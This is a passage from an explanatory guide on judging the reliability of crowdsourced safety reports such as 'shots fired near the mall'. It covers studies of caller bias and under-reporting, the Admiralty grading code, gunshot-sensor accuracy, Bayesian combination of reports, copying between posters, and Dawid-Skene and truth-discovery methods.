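The study measured the share of calls that were unfounded, so an overall increase in calling would not by itself explain the result. But it compared neighborhoods, so it does not prove that the newcomers made the extra unfounded calls. "Unfounded" is also an imperfect label, because a prowler can leave before officers arrive. A summarizer that used a single citywide false-report rate would overstate the reliability of suspicion calls from a rapidly changing neighborhood, because the rate depends on the place and can change as people move in.

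An experiment in *Making the call* (Sola and Kubrin, 2023) seems at first to contradict this. Sola and Kubrin recruited 2,038 US adults online and randomly assigned each to hear one of four 27-second audio scenes. In every scene, the listener wakes to a car alarm and sees two young men, described as either white or Black, arguing beside the car. In the ambiguous version, the listener can't tell what is going on. In the serious version, one man breaks the car's window with what appears to be a gun. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they wanted to call the police.

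| Scene | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| Serious | 81.9 | 81.5 |

The researchers had publicly registered their prediction that people would be more eager to call about the Black men, but they found no significant difference on average in either version. The men's behavior moved the average by about 40 points, while their race moved it by less than one.

Political views made a difference only in the ambiguous scene with Black men. Very liberal participants scored 19.6 points lower than liberal, moderate and conservative participants, and very conservative ones scored 13.9 points higher. Sola and Kubrin argue that this split could lead to more calls even though the average stays the same, because it takes only one caller to bring the police. Their argument works if people call only when they feel strongly. Ten witnesses who all score 42 might make no call,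 but if nine score 36 and one scores 96, somebody probably calls, even though the average is still 42.

This helps reconcile the two studies. The experiment measured what a broad sample of people wanted to do about a single fixed scene, while the 911 study measured real calls, which come disproportionately from the people who were most alarmed. Neighborhoods also differ in their politics and in how well residents know each other. Newcomers might report a longtime resident just because they don't recognize him, which could raise the number of unfounded calls without any difference in how the average American responds to race.

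Both studies leave room for other explanations. Participants responded with a slider rather than making a real phone call, they may have hidden views that they thought would look bad, and a different scene might have produced a different result. The sample was also more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that every caller is biased, but it doesn't show that the reports reaching an app are free of bias.

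Who reports also depends on the channel. Poorer areas of Los Angeles posted less on Neighbors, but Sola and Kubrin describe a study by Schaible and Hughes in which disadvantaged neighborhoods in a Pacific Northwest city made comparatively many calls to police, even after allowing for crime. An app that draws on both posts and dispatch audio may therefore need to correct them in opposite directions.

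### Estimating under-reporting from duplicates

When a city receives few complaints from a neighborhood, the total doesn't show whether residents have few problems or seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) distinguishes the two using repeated reports of the same incident. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and any later ones show how readily people there report it.

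For each incident, the method starts a clock at the first report and stops it when the city inspects the problem, or after a set maximum time. It counts the further reports that arrive in between, leaving out repeats by the same person. Then it adds up the results for all incidents of one type in one area:

reporting speed = further reports ÷ days on the clock

If people report an incident independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the average wait between the incident and its first report is 1 divided by that rate.

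Suppose two areas each have 60 reported fallen branches and a total of 120 days of observation. The first area receives 30 further reports, or 0.25 a day, so the average wait for a report is four days. The second receives 60, or 0.5 a day, so its average wait is two days. If every branch lies in the street for four days before someone clears it, the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − e^(−speed × 4), which is 63% in the first area and 86% in the second. Dividing 60 by these probabilities gives about 95 branches in the first area and 69 in the second, a difference of over a third. Estimating these totals requires an estimate of how long branches lie in the street, but calculating the reporting speed does not.

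Comparing how readily residents report problems requires dividing the number of reports by the time residents had to make them. In New York's data on street trees, Liu and colleagues found that Manhattan had the fastest reporting of the five boroughs and Brooklyn the slowest, after allowing for this time and for the type of problem. Yet each incident drew an average of only 1.12 reports in Manhattan, compared with 1.67 in Brooklyn. Inspectors reached a typical Manhattan incident in 2.25 days and a typical Brooklyn one in 8.68, so a second Manhattan resident had much less time to complain.

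Their New York data covered 223,416 requests from 2017 to 2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting speed differed by up to a factor of three between smaller areas. Neighborhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents tended to report faster. More than 900,000 requests from Chicago also showed large gaps between areas, although some demographic patterns differed.

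The researchers tested their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on August 4, 2020. Because they knew roughly when the damage occurred, they could measure the real delays. When they grouped incidents by predicted delay, the predictions matched the real averages closely, with a correlation of 0.88 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore good for adjusting totals but poor at predicting when someone will report a particular tree. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a paper on handling New York's complaints, recommends applying the correction before training an AI system on complaint data.

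### What a summarizer can correct

Liu and colleagues suggest that their method could work for 911 calls about incidents that several people witness independently. On a safety app, it would work best for public problems that last a while, such as flooding, a fire or a fallen power line. Outdoor gunfire is harder because it lasts only seconds, though many people may hear it.

To use the method, an app has to keep the time and author of every report. A summarizer that merges five posts into one sentence and discards the originals loses the information needed for the correction. The app should also stop counting once it sends an alert or displays the first post prominently, because after that some people will repeat what they have read, and some witnesses will stay quiet because somebody has already posted. The resident near the mall who posted and called 911 should count once.

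The method cannot detect false reports. If a whole neighborhood hears fireworks and 20 people post about shots, the duplicates measure how readily people there report loud bangs, not whether the bangs were gunfire. The New York analysis avoided much of this problem by using only incidents that city staff had inspected. The method also does not work well for events inside homes, where people who might report are likely to talk to each other, or for areas where nobody uses the app and there are no duplicates to count.

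Checks that do not depend on residents can fill some of these gaps. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York 311 reports with about a million government inspections of things like streets, parks and rat infestations. It excluded inspections the city had made in response to complaints, since those would have carried the same bias. Estimates from a model trained only on reports barely tracked real conditions, with a correlation of 0.10. Adding the inspections raised the correlation to 0.53.

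The model that learned only from reports was still better at predicting future reports, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24. A developer who tested a danger map by checking whether it predicted next month's posts would therefore have picked the worse model. Police findings are the nearest equivalent to inspections for a safety app, but officers usually go where someone has called them, so their findings can show how many reports were false but much less about events that nobody reported.

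Gunshot sensors come closer to an independent check. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2023) compared 12.1 million 911 calls with 55,523 gunshots that microphones had detected in 13 US cities in 2020. In the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, detected gunshots more than doubled while calls fell by nearly a quarter, so an app that relied on call volume would have shown cities becoming calmer when shootings had in fact surged. Calls per gunshot dropped by about half and stayed low until the end of the year in majority-Black, majority-Hispanic and majority-white neighborhoods alike.

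The ratio is a rough measure because it includes calls about all kinds of incidents, although Ang and colleagues found similar results using only calls about shots. The sensors also make mistakes. The researchers excluded the Fourth of July and New Year because of fireworks, so sensors would be a poor check on the mall report in early July. But the sudden drop shows that developers need to update their estimates of reporting rates, especially after an event that changes how people feel about the police.

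Even a good correction for underreporting applies only to totals. If residents of one area report a third of their break-ins, an app can reasonably estimate that the true total is three times the number reported, but not that any particular post is three times as likely to be true. When a newcomer asks an assistant which of two neighborhoods is safer, the assistant should avoid ranking them by number of posts. If it has no estimate of the reporting rates, it can say that few people use the app in one of them, so a lack of posts there is weak evidence that it is safe.

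Posts about suspicious people may not describe an offense at all, so scaling them up to correct for under-reporting would add suspects who don't exist. It would be better to leave these posts out of crime totals unless they describe something the person did. Ring asks users in its guidelines to consider what behavior made them suspicious, and Nextdoor has redesigned its posting form with a similar aim, but a summarizer still has to check whether the finished post describes that behavior.

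## Grading and checking a single report

To determine whether anyone fired a gun near the mall tonight, a system has to judge one report on its own evidence, often within minutes, because corrected crime totals cannot show whether a particular event happened. It should first split the report into separate claims, since a single grade for the whole post can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. It should also distinguish what the author saw or heard from what the author concluded, and record the time, place and provenance. Then it can grade the source and the content, choose checks that might change the grade, and write down what remains unknown.

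### Taking a report apart

"Shots fired near the mall" contains at least four claims: there were loud sounds, a gun made them, they came from near the mall, and it happened just now. The resident can vouch for the sounds, but the gun is a guess about their cause, and the accuracy of the location depends on how well people can locate a sound at night. A system that separates these claims can accept that there were loud sounds while doubting that a gun made them.

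Claims about people need the same treatment. In the Neighbors video of "6 gang members", gang membership was the author's inference. One workable test is whether a camera or microphone in the author's position could have recorded what the report describes. A camera could record a man trying car door handles, but not that he was "casing" the street or "doesn't live here". A summarizer can apply this test to each sentence, then omit any inference or attribute it to the author.

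A form can help separate observations from conclusions by asking for them in different questions. The US Department of Homeland Security's *What is Suspicious Activity?* asks people who report suspicious activity to describe who or what they saw, when, where, and why it is suspicious. If "why" had its own box, the mall resident might have written "five loud bangs" in one box and "I think they were shots" in another.

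The system should store three times: when the event happened, when the author wrote about it, and when the software collected the post. Without the first two, software can issue a false alert from an old post, as happened in Boulder. The system should also store both where the author was and where the noise came from, since a phone's location shows only the first.

Provenance includes how the author knows. Someone who heard the bangs has different evidence from someone whose sister texted about them. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence agencies learn from informants, treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives being passed on. If someone with a reliability of 0.9 repeats a source with a reliability of 0.5, the combined reliability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is not the probability that the claim is true, because a garbled message can still be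 right by luck.

Errors accumulate when a report passes through several steps, even if each step is fairly reliable. If the dispatcher, the transcription software and the summarizer each preserve the word "possible" nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the word survives all three steps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. More than a quarter of the summaries would then present a possible shooting as a definite one. Comparing the final text with the original recording, instead of with the previous step, would catch the error wherever it occurred.

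### What the posting form can fix

A missing detail is easiest to get while the person reporting still has the app open. Nextdoor changed its form in 2016 after criticism that members were engaging in racial profiling. In *Here's Where Neighborhood Social Network Nextdoor Is Moving Next*, Rao (2016) describes members posting about "sketchy characters" who were really somebody's Black or brown guest, or a fellow neighbor. The new form asked about behavior before appearance. One prompt asked users whether what they saw would still seem suspicious if they left out race or ethnicity.

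In that article, the often-repeated claim that the form cut racial profiling posts by 75% comes from an interview with Nirav Tolia, then Nextdoor's chief executive. Rao doesn't give the number of posts, the time period, a comparison group or a definition of a profiling post, or say who classified the posts. The figure is therefore the company's own claim, with no published method.

Even if the count was accurate, its meaning depends on how many other posts people wrote. Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety posts involved profiling under the old form and 25 of 500 did under the new one. The number of profiling posts would have fallen by 75%, but their share would only have halved, from 10% to 5%. The form would also have deterred 425 other posts, some of which might have been useful warnings. A fair test would assign neighborhoods to the old or new form at random, have raters judge the posts without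 knowing which form produced them, and count the useful reports lost as well as the profiling avoided.

A form also changes what people write more easily than what they notice. A resident who is suspicious of a man because he is Black can learn to write "walking slowly, looking at houses". Friedman, Heydari and colleagues raised this problem in *Ring Neighbors & NPSS*, an audit for the Policing Project at New York University's law school. Ring invited the audit and gave them internal documents and interviews with staff. They found that people at Ring moderated every original post on Neighbors, which many social platforms do not do. But a moderator sees only the text, which may show no prejudice even when prejudice led its author to report the conduct.

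During the audit, Ring removed post categories that made profiling more likely and prohibited certain posts about conduct that could have an innocent explanation. A rule about conduct doesn't require a moderator to guess the author's motives, so it can stop some posts that a search for prejudiced language would miss. It will also occasionally block a correct suspicion. Official posts need a good form too. The underlying crime was unclear in 15% of the police requests for video that Friedman and colleagues examined, and Ring then fixed this gap.

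Every extra question takes time and makes some people give up on reporting, which matters more for a fire than for a stolen package. An app could accept an urgent post at once and ask its questions afterwards, while it runs other checks. For the mall, the useful questions are what the resident saw or heard, where the resident was at the time, and whether the incident is still going on.

### Grading the source and the content

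The best-known grading scheme is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. It grades the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
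| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean "unknown" and are not the bottom of the scale. Software that sorted the letters alphabetically would rank a newcomer (F) below an author with a record of false reports (E).

Under NATO's 2003 wording, an analyst may give a 1 only when the information is certain to come from a different source than what is already on file. Otherwise, the best available grade is 2. A single report therefore can't get a 1, however vivid it is. The mall post and the radio clip can't get a 1 together either, because they may have come from the same person.

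The letter is harder to use on a safety app. It depends on a source's past performance, and a resident who has never reported gunfire has none, so most people who file reports would get an F. A developer could instead grade people by what their accounts show. *From Unreliable Sources* describes a proposal to grade people on Twitter by their number of followers, how often they posted, their profile picture and their grammatical mistakes. The essay objects that these measures would give high marks to articulate, influential conspiracy theorists' theories. On a safety app, marking people down for grammar would also penalize those writing in a second language, even though they are just as able to hear a gunshot.

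An author's record of accurate reports is better evidence, but only for the same kind of claim. Forty correct posts about lost cats are weak evidence that someone can tell a pistol shot from a firecracker. A malicious user could also build up a record of such posts to make a later lie more believable. The essay warns of the same tactic against analysts, in which an adversary feeds them a stream of true but trivial information before slipping in one harmful lie.

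#### How consistently people use the code

People apply the code unevenly. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments that showed this. In 1968, researchers found that graders mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3, although they were told to judge source and content separately. The second grade adds almost no information when it nearly always matches the first.

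In a 1975 study, US Army captains used graded information to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, and separately gave each grade a probability. In a third of the cases, a captain's probabilities either contradicted the earlier choice or failed to support it. Since the same person could interpret a grade differently across two tasks, there is little reason to expect two moderators to interpret it the same way.

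Kelly and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades without the underlying information and rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, trustworthy, informative and usable information with those grades would be. They answered some questions twice, which showed how stable their judgments were.

The wording of the question could reverse how the analysts ranked two pieces of information. They rated information graded E1 (bad source, confirmed content) as more accurate than information graded A5 (excellent source, improbable content), but they rated A5 as more trustworthy. A developer who asks moderators or a language model "How trustworthy is this post?" may therefore get an opinion of the person who posted it. It is safer to ask how likely the claim is to be true.

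An earlier study suggested that people are least consistent when the letter and number disagree. When Kelly and colleagues scored consistency differently, that pattern disappeared, and they consider the question unresolved. Their experiments are a limited guide to skilled use, since only 62% of the analysts were familiar with the scales and nobody saw a real report. But analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, so hiring people with an intelligence background may not be enough to make grades consistent. A company could measure how much its own graders disagree by having several of them grade the same sample of reports separately.

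#### Turning grades into a probability

The deeper criticism in *From Unreliable Sources* is that the code leaves two grades side by side without combining them. The essay's remedy is Bayes' rule, a formula for updating an estimate when new evidence arrives:

probability of the event, given the report = (base rate × chance of this report if the event happened) ÷ overall chance of this report

For a post about shots at the mall on an ordinary evening, the probability of real gunfire is (0.01 × 0.60) ÷ 0.03 = 0.20. This matches the count of real gunfire on 6 of the 30 evenings with posts.

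The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence the report itself provides. It is the probability of the report if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event did not. Residents post about shots on 60% of evenings with gunfire and on about 2.4% of evenings without it, so the ratio is about 25. Both figures are necessary because someone who posts "shots" after every loud noise will report nearly all the real gunfire, and would look like an excellent source if judged on that figure alone.

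The same post from the same author is weaker evidence in early July. If fireworks lead somebody to post about shots on 10% of evenings without gunfire, the likelihood ratio falls to 6 and the probability of gunfire to about 6%.

AI systems should not ignore warnings just because the base rate is low. The essay describes intelligence failures caused by both believing false reports and dismissing true ones. Analysts believed implausible claims from trusted sources, such as the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. In 1973, Israeli intelligence ignored informants who warned of Egypt's plan to attack, because it clung to its earlier expectations. A post that raises the chance of gunfire from 1% to 20% is probably wrong, but it is still a very good reason to check.

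### When the claim is about a person

The Admiralty code grades whether something happened, not whether it is a sign of danger. A post about a man looking at houses can earn a high grade for truth even if he is not a burglar. The US government has had to judge what reported conduct means in its Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative, which began in 2007. Local police send reports to fusion centers, where agencies pool intelligence. According to Courthouse News, analysts there share a report with the FBI and others if they decide that the conduct fits one of 16 defined behaviors and has a potential link to terrorism.

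The first version of the standard, from the federal Information Sharing Environment, covered behavior that "may be indicative" of planning for terrorism or crime, which could describe almost any behavior. In 2009 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) narrowed this to observed behavior "reasonably indicative" of such planning, and emphasized behavior over traits such as race, ethnicity, national origin and religious affiliation (ODNI, 2009). A trained analyst reviews each police submission before it is shared, according to a presentation by the Nationwide SAR Initiative (2018). The presentation also lists school violence and cyber security among the subjects of a "refresh" that widened the program's scope.

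Civil-liberties groups consider even the narrower wording too loose. The ACLU's *More About Suspicious Activity Reporting* notes the program manager's acknowledgment that this wording requires less than "reasonable suspicion", the level of evidence police need to stop someone briefly. The FBI also kept a separate standard with the older "may be indicative" wording, so conduct that failed the narrower test could still pass the FBI's. In a 2014 lawsuit, the ACLU argued that the program had swept up innocent Americans without any demonstrable benefit against terrorism. The plaintiffs had drawn attention for conduct that included buying computers at Best Buy and, for one of them, waiting for his mother at a train station.

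A federal appeals court ruled for the government, finding that the standard was not arbitrary, according to Justia's summary of *Gill v. DOJ* (2019). The court also held that the government had not needed to invite public comment, partly because the standard leaves analysts significant discretion. That discretion is a weakness in a filter, since two careful analysts can reach different conclusions about the same conduct.

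Compliance with a reporting policy is a poor measure of whether the policy works. Audits by the Los Angeles Office of the Inspector General, which oversees the city's police, repeatedly found high compliance with the reporting policy there. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2021), which opposes the reporting program, quotes the police department's former counterterrorism head as saying that it produced "a lot of white noise" and occasional "gold nuggets". Citing the Los Angeles Times, the Coalition adds that none of the nuggets appeared to have led to a conviction. Convictions are an incomplete measure, because a report can help an investigation in other ways. But officers can complete every form correctly about people who have done nothing wrong. An app that audits only whether moderators followed its policy would miss the same problem.

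Requiring a post to describe behavior is useful but too weak, since buying a computer is behavior. The test should be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the behavior is among people planning a crime than among everyone else. Delivery drivers, visitors and people hunting for an apartment all walk slowly and look at house numbers, but few people with innocent intentions try the handle of every car on a street. A summarizer should repeat a claim about a stranger only when it describes a specific act that is much more common among people planning a crime, and then it should report the act and leave out the word "burglar". A looser test might be defensible for a file that only trained analysts read, but neighbors may treat the same text as a reason to confront somebody.

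### Checks, and how each one fails

A check is worth running if it will finish in time and its result would probably depend on whether the claim is true. Searching news sites for a shooting said to have happened three minutes ago fails the second condition, because there would be no article either way.

A search for older copies of a post, including its pictures, can expose a recycled warning. It fails when the original was private or deleted, or when somebody has reworded the text or cropped the image, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a post is new. Matches can also mislead, because short phrases such as "shots fired near the mall" recur every summer, and a system that rejected them as copies would eventually reject a report of a real shooting.

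Official feeds work well for hazards that instruments or utilities measure, such as earthquakes and power cuts. For crime, they may only repeat the claim the system is checking. A police log entry reading "shots fired, mall" can mean that officers found casings or that one person called, and the system needs to determine which. An empty feed proves little if the agency posts late, covers a different area or encrypts its radio.

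Software or a reviewer can compare the signs, buildings, weather and shadows in a photograph or video with the claimed place and time. This can rule out a picture from another town, but it is less effective against a genuine picture taken at the right spot a year earlier. A missing location tag proves nothing, because ordinary copying can remove it. AI-made images may show events that never happened, so even a picture that passes every visual check needs independent evidence, such as surveillance footage.

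A call to the agency can settle a case quickly, as it did when Athol's dispatchers rang the police in Orange. But the agency may not know about the incident yet, or another agency may be handling it. If every app calls about every post, the calls will tie up dispatchers who need to answer emergencies. Calls make sense only for claims that would frighten many people and that simpler checks have not resolved.

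#### Sensors

In February 2023, San Jose, California, began piloting gunshot sensors from the security company Flock Safety. The sensors sent police 123 alerts in the first four months. According to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024), the city confirmed that 50% were gunfire and 34% were false alarms, with causes including fireworks, construction noise and backfiring cars. The other 16% were unresolved, so the true share of gunfire was between 50% and 66%.

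After Flock recalibrated the sensors in July, 81% of alerts were confirmed gunfire, 7% were false and 12% remained undetermined. The improvement is large, but comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of the recalibration from the effect of changes in the noises themselves. Wired found that San Jose appeared to be the only city that required its police to publish such figures, so developers elsewhere may have no comparable data.

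Even the better figure does not apply directly to the mall in July. Among the resolved alerts after recalibration, 81 were right for every 7 that were wrong, or 92%. If fireworks made false alerts five times as common, 35 would be wrong for every 81 that were right, and the figure would drop to 70%. These percentages also cover only the alerts the sensors sent, not the shots they missed, so the lack of an alert doesn't prove that a resident was mistaken.

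#### Human reviewers

Reviewers can notice an absurd phrase or a missing qualifier in a report, but they cannot confirm a shooting from its text alone. They need the original audio or post, the results of other checks, and permission to leave a question open.

Nextdoor worked with police in Boulder and Longmont after false alerts there. Firehouse reported that Nextdoor's added checks for mass shootings also cover wildfires, but did not specify what the checks involve. Nextdoor also gave local public agencies access to a map of its alerts so that they can flag or correct errors in their own areas. The map lets people with firsthand knowledge respond without waiting for a phone call. But somebody at the agency has to be watching it, perhaps at night and in the middle of an emergency, and residents may read an alert before the agency corrects it.

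Watch Duty, the nonprofit that supplies Ring with wildfire information, relies on trained volunteers to vet wildfire reports, whereas Nextdoor describes adding human oversight "as needed". Volunteer vetting suits wildfires because they can burn for hours, crews keep describing them over the radio, and the smoke is visible from far away. A volunteer who takes five minutes to check a report therefore has new evidence to look at. Outdoor gunfire, however, may be over before anyone opens the post. A crime app could copy the training and the clear responsibility, but it should not expect volunteers to resolve a report of possible gunfire as surely as a report of a wildfire.

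#### AI models as checkers

An AI model with search tools can run many of these checks in seconds, such as looking for older copies, comparing an address with a map, matching a photograph to a street and listening to the radio clip again. But when news is breaking, little has been published yet, and what has been published may derive from the post under review. A model that finds "shots fired near mall" on another app may count it as confirmation. If it finds nothing, it may conclude that the report is false, when nobody has had time to write about it.

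Developers can reduce both risks by making the model label each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown, and attach the evidence for each label, with its time and origin. Software can then reject any "supported" label that rests on a copy of the original report. When developers test the checker on past incidents, they must restrict it to material that existed at the time. Otherwise, a model with access to the next day's news about a shooting will look far better at verifying it than it would have been ten minutes after it happened.

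### Grading "shots fired near the mall"

At 9:44 the system has a post from an account with no record of similar reports, so it grades the source F. The app asks its follow-up questions, and the resident replies: "Five loud bangs from the direction of the mall, around 9:40. I was at home and saw nothing. It's stopped." The reply took the resident a few seconds, and the system can now grade each claim separately.

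| Claim | Basis | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There were about five loud bangs | Heard directly | F2 | Other residents nearby, a recording |
| They came from near the mall | Judged by ear from home | F3 | People at the mall, a sensor |
| They were gunshots | Inferred from the sound | F4 | Casings, damage, a witness, fireworks debris |
| Someone is hurt or in danger | No evidence either way | F6 | People at the mall, officers at the scene |

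The bangs get a 2 because loud noises are common on a July evening and the resident had little reason to invent one. Gunfire gets a 4 because the estimates above put its probability at about 20% on an ordinary evening and 6% in fireworks season. The Admiralty code attaches no official percentages to its numbers, so another grader could defend a 3 on an ordinary evening. The system should therefore store the probability and the reasons for it along with the grade.

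The last grade is the easiest to get wrong. Somebody listening from home would not know whether anyone was hurt, so the resident's silence about injuries does not make them unlikely. The next person or program will take an F6 to mean that nobody has looked, whereas they would take a 5 to mean that the evidence points against injuries.

The easiest useful check is to ask users at the mall a question such as "Did you hear or see anything in the last ten minutes?" This wording avoids the word "shots", which would encourage people to interpret a bang as gunfire. Searching for older copies would add little, since the resident has just described the event in detail, and calling dispatch would probably reveal only that a car is on its way. If the area has sensors, the system can also look for an alert at about 9:40.

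Until officers arrive, the record might read: "One resident at home heard roughly five bangs from the direction of the mall at around 9:40 p.m. and saw nothing. The bangs have stopped. The cause is unknown, and there is no information about injuries. Police are on their way."

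## Combining several reports of the same event

Suppose two more people post about shots near the mall a few minutes after the first resident does. The three posts may be much better evidence than one if the later posters heard the bangs themselves, but not if they only read the first post.

### The update rule

Combining reports is easiest with odds, which are the probability that an event happened divided by the probability that it did not. If the chance of gunfire is 2%, the odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. Bayes' rule gives one equation for gunfire and another for no gunfire, and both contain the overall chance of the report. Dividing one equation by the other cancels that term and leaves:

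posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the report, and posterior odds are the odds after it. When another report arrives, the latest posterior odds become its prior odds. If each author's chance of posting depends only on whether there was gunfire, and not on anyone else's post, the system can multiply the ratios:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × ratio of report 3

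Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

The earlier mall figures described whether anybody would post on a given evening, but combining posts requires figures for each resident. Suppose now that the base rate of gunfire is 2%, and that a resident within earshot posts about shots with probability 0.5 if there was gunfire and 0.05 if there was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10, so one report raises the odds from 0.0204 to 0.204, a probability of 17%. Two independent reports raise the probability to 67%, and three raise it to 95%.

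These figures assume that only the three people who posted could have done so. A resident within earshot stays quiet with probability 0.5 after gunfire and 0.95 otherwise, so each silent resident multiplies the odds of gunfire by 0.53. If seven other residents were in earshot with the app open and none of them posted, the probability of gunfire falls from 95% to 19%. An app rarely has data on who was close enough to hear, but it can ask people nearby and count both the yes and no answers.

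### What copying does to the total

Someone who would repeat the first post regardless of what happened is equally likely to post whether or not there was gunfire. The repeated post therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that there was gunfire. The same is true of the radio clip that came from the resident's own 911 call.

Many cases fall in between. Suppose each later author repeats the first post with probability 0.5 and otherwise judges alone. If there was gunfire, the chance of a later post is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. If there was no gunfire, it is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.525. Each later report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.43.

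| Reports | Independent | Later authors copy half the time | Later authors always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Two | 67% | 23% | 17% |
| Three | 95% | 29% | 17% |

If later posters copy earlier reports half the time, their posts lose far more than half of their value as evidence, because copying makes mistaken posts common. When there is no gunfire, the chance of a later post rises from 5% to more than 50%. Even a 10% chance of copying would cut the likelihood ratio of each later report from 10 to 3.8, and three reports would then give a 75% probability of gunfire instead of 95%.

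A system therefore needs to estimate how likely each author is to have copied an earlier post. The most useful evidence is the app's log, which can show whether the app had displayed the first post to the later author. Similar wording is a weaker sign, since people who hear the same bangs tend to use the same few words.

### Firsthand reports that share a mistake

Reports can be wrong for the same reason even when nobody copied anyone else. Suppose all the mistaken posts come from fireworks, which go off on one in ten evenings without gunfire, and each resident in earshot has a 50% chance of posting about shots when they do. Each resident then posts mistakenly on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of evenings without gunfire, so one report still has a ratio of 10.

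But fireworks that fool one resident are likely to fool the neighbors. The chance that all three post is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 with gunfire and 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 without it, so the ratio for all three together is still 10. The probability of gunfire therefore stays at 17%, the same as if two of them had copied the other, even though all three are honest and heard the bangs themselves.

The system would learn more from a witness who was unlikely to have mistaken fireworks for gunfire, such as a shopper in the parking lot who saw a gun. It should look for different kinds of evidence before looking for more posts of the same kind.

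### Learning who is reliable without knowing the truth

The update rule requires each resident's error rates, but police confirm too few incidents to measure those rates directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate such rates without knowing the right answers. They studied patient records, where doctors' accounts of the same patient can conflict.

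Suppose an app has asked the same residents about many past noises, and each resident answered "shots" or "not shots". The method then works as follows:

1. Guess the cause of each noise, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Calculate how often each resident answered "shots" when the cause was gunfire and when it was not, and how common gunfire was overall.
3. Put those rates into the update rule to get a new probability of gunfire for each noise.
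4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they barely change.

Developers don't have to write this themselves. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene* is a ready-made version that runs for up to 100 rounds by default.

Weighing reports by each person's reliability can overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which three people label an item that has a 20% chance of being in category 1. In the mall case, this would mean a 20% chance of gunfire before anyone reports, with two residents answering "shots" and a third answering "not shots". The first two recognize real gunfire 75% and 65% of the time, and they mistake other sounds for gunfire 40% and 30% of the time. For the third, these rates are 90% and 20%. The probability of gunfire is then 11%, because the third resident's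 more reliable answer outweighs the other two.

Most safety apps lack the data for this method, which requires the same people to answer repeatedly. A typical resident may post about gunfire once in ten years. The method also needs people to report that they heard nothing unusual, which few do unless the app asks. A developer could instead group everyone's answers by kind of report, such as "heard from home" or "seen from the parking lot", and estimate an error rate for each kind.

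In computer science, truth discovery methods jointly estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of their claims. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve of them. One, GuessLCA, treats whether a source knows the truth separately from whether it reports the truth honestly, which suits an honest resident who heard bangs from home but couldn't know what caused them. A source's reliability can also vary by subject, and one of the comparison methods in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each source's expertise in each domain.

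Other methods look for copying. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes a 2009 method by Dong and colleagues that reduces a source's vote if it appears to copy another source. The main clue is shared mistakes. As *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains, this clue disappears when the original source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to share. It also works poorly on yes-or-no claims, because two people can independently make the same mistake, such as taking fireworks for gunfire. A more specific shared mistake is better evidence, so two posts that misspell a street name in the same way probably have a common origin.

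### When most sources share one error

Methods that learn reliability from agreement fail badly when the majority is wrong. For example, suppose five residents classify 100 noises, all of them fireworks. Three belong to the same group chat and always answer "shots", while the other two always answer "not shots". The majority vote labels every noise as gunfire. Step 2 then rates the three chat members as always right and the two correct residents as always wrong, and later rounds reinforce the mistake.

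In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) found the same failure among 13 AI agents built on five underlying models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, six agents built on one weak model scored between 43% and 49%, while four built on a stronger model scored between 76% and 83%. Methods that reward agreement ranked the six weak agents as the most reliable. Looking for shared mistakes didn't help when such a group was the majority, because its mistakes then looked like correct answers.

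Berti-Equille's remedy gives agents that share a model about one vote in total, so six agents using the same model count for about a sixth of a vote each. Compared with majority vote, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000. It made results worse when the largest group was also the most accurate, and Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish cases where the remedy helps from cases where it hurts without some known correct answers.

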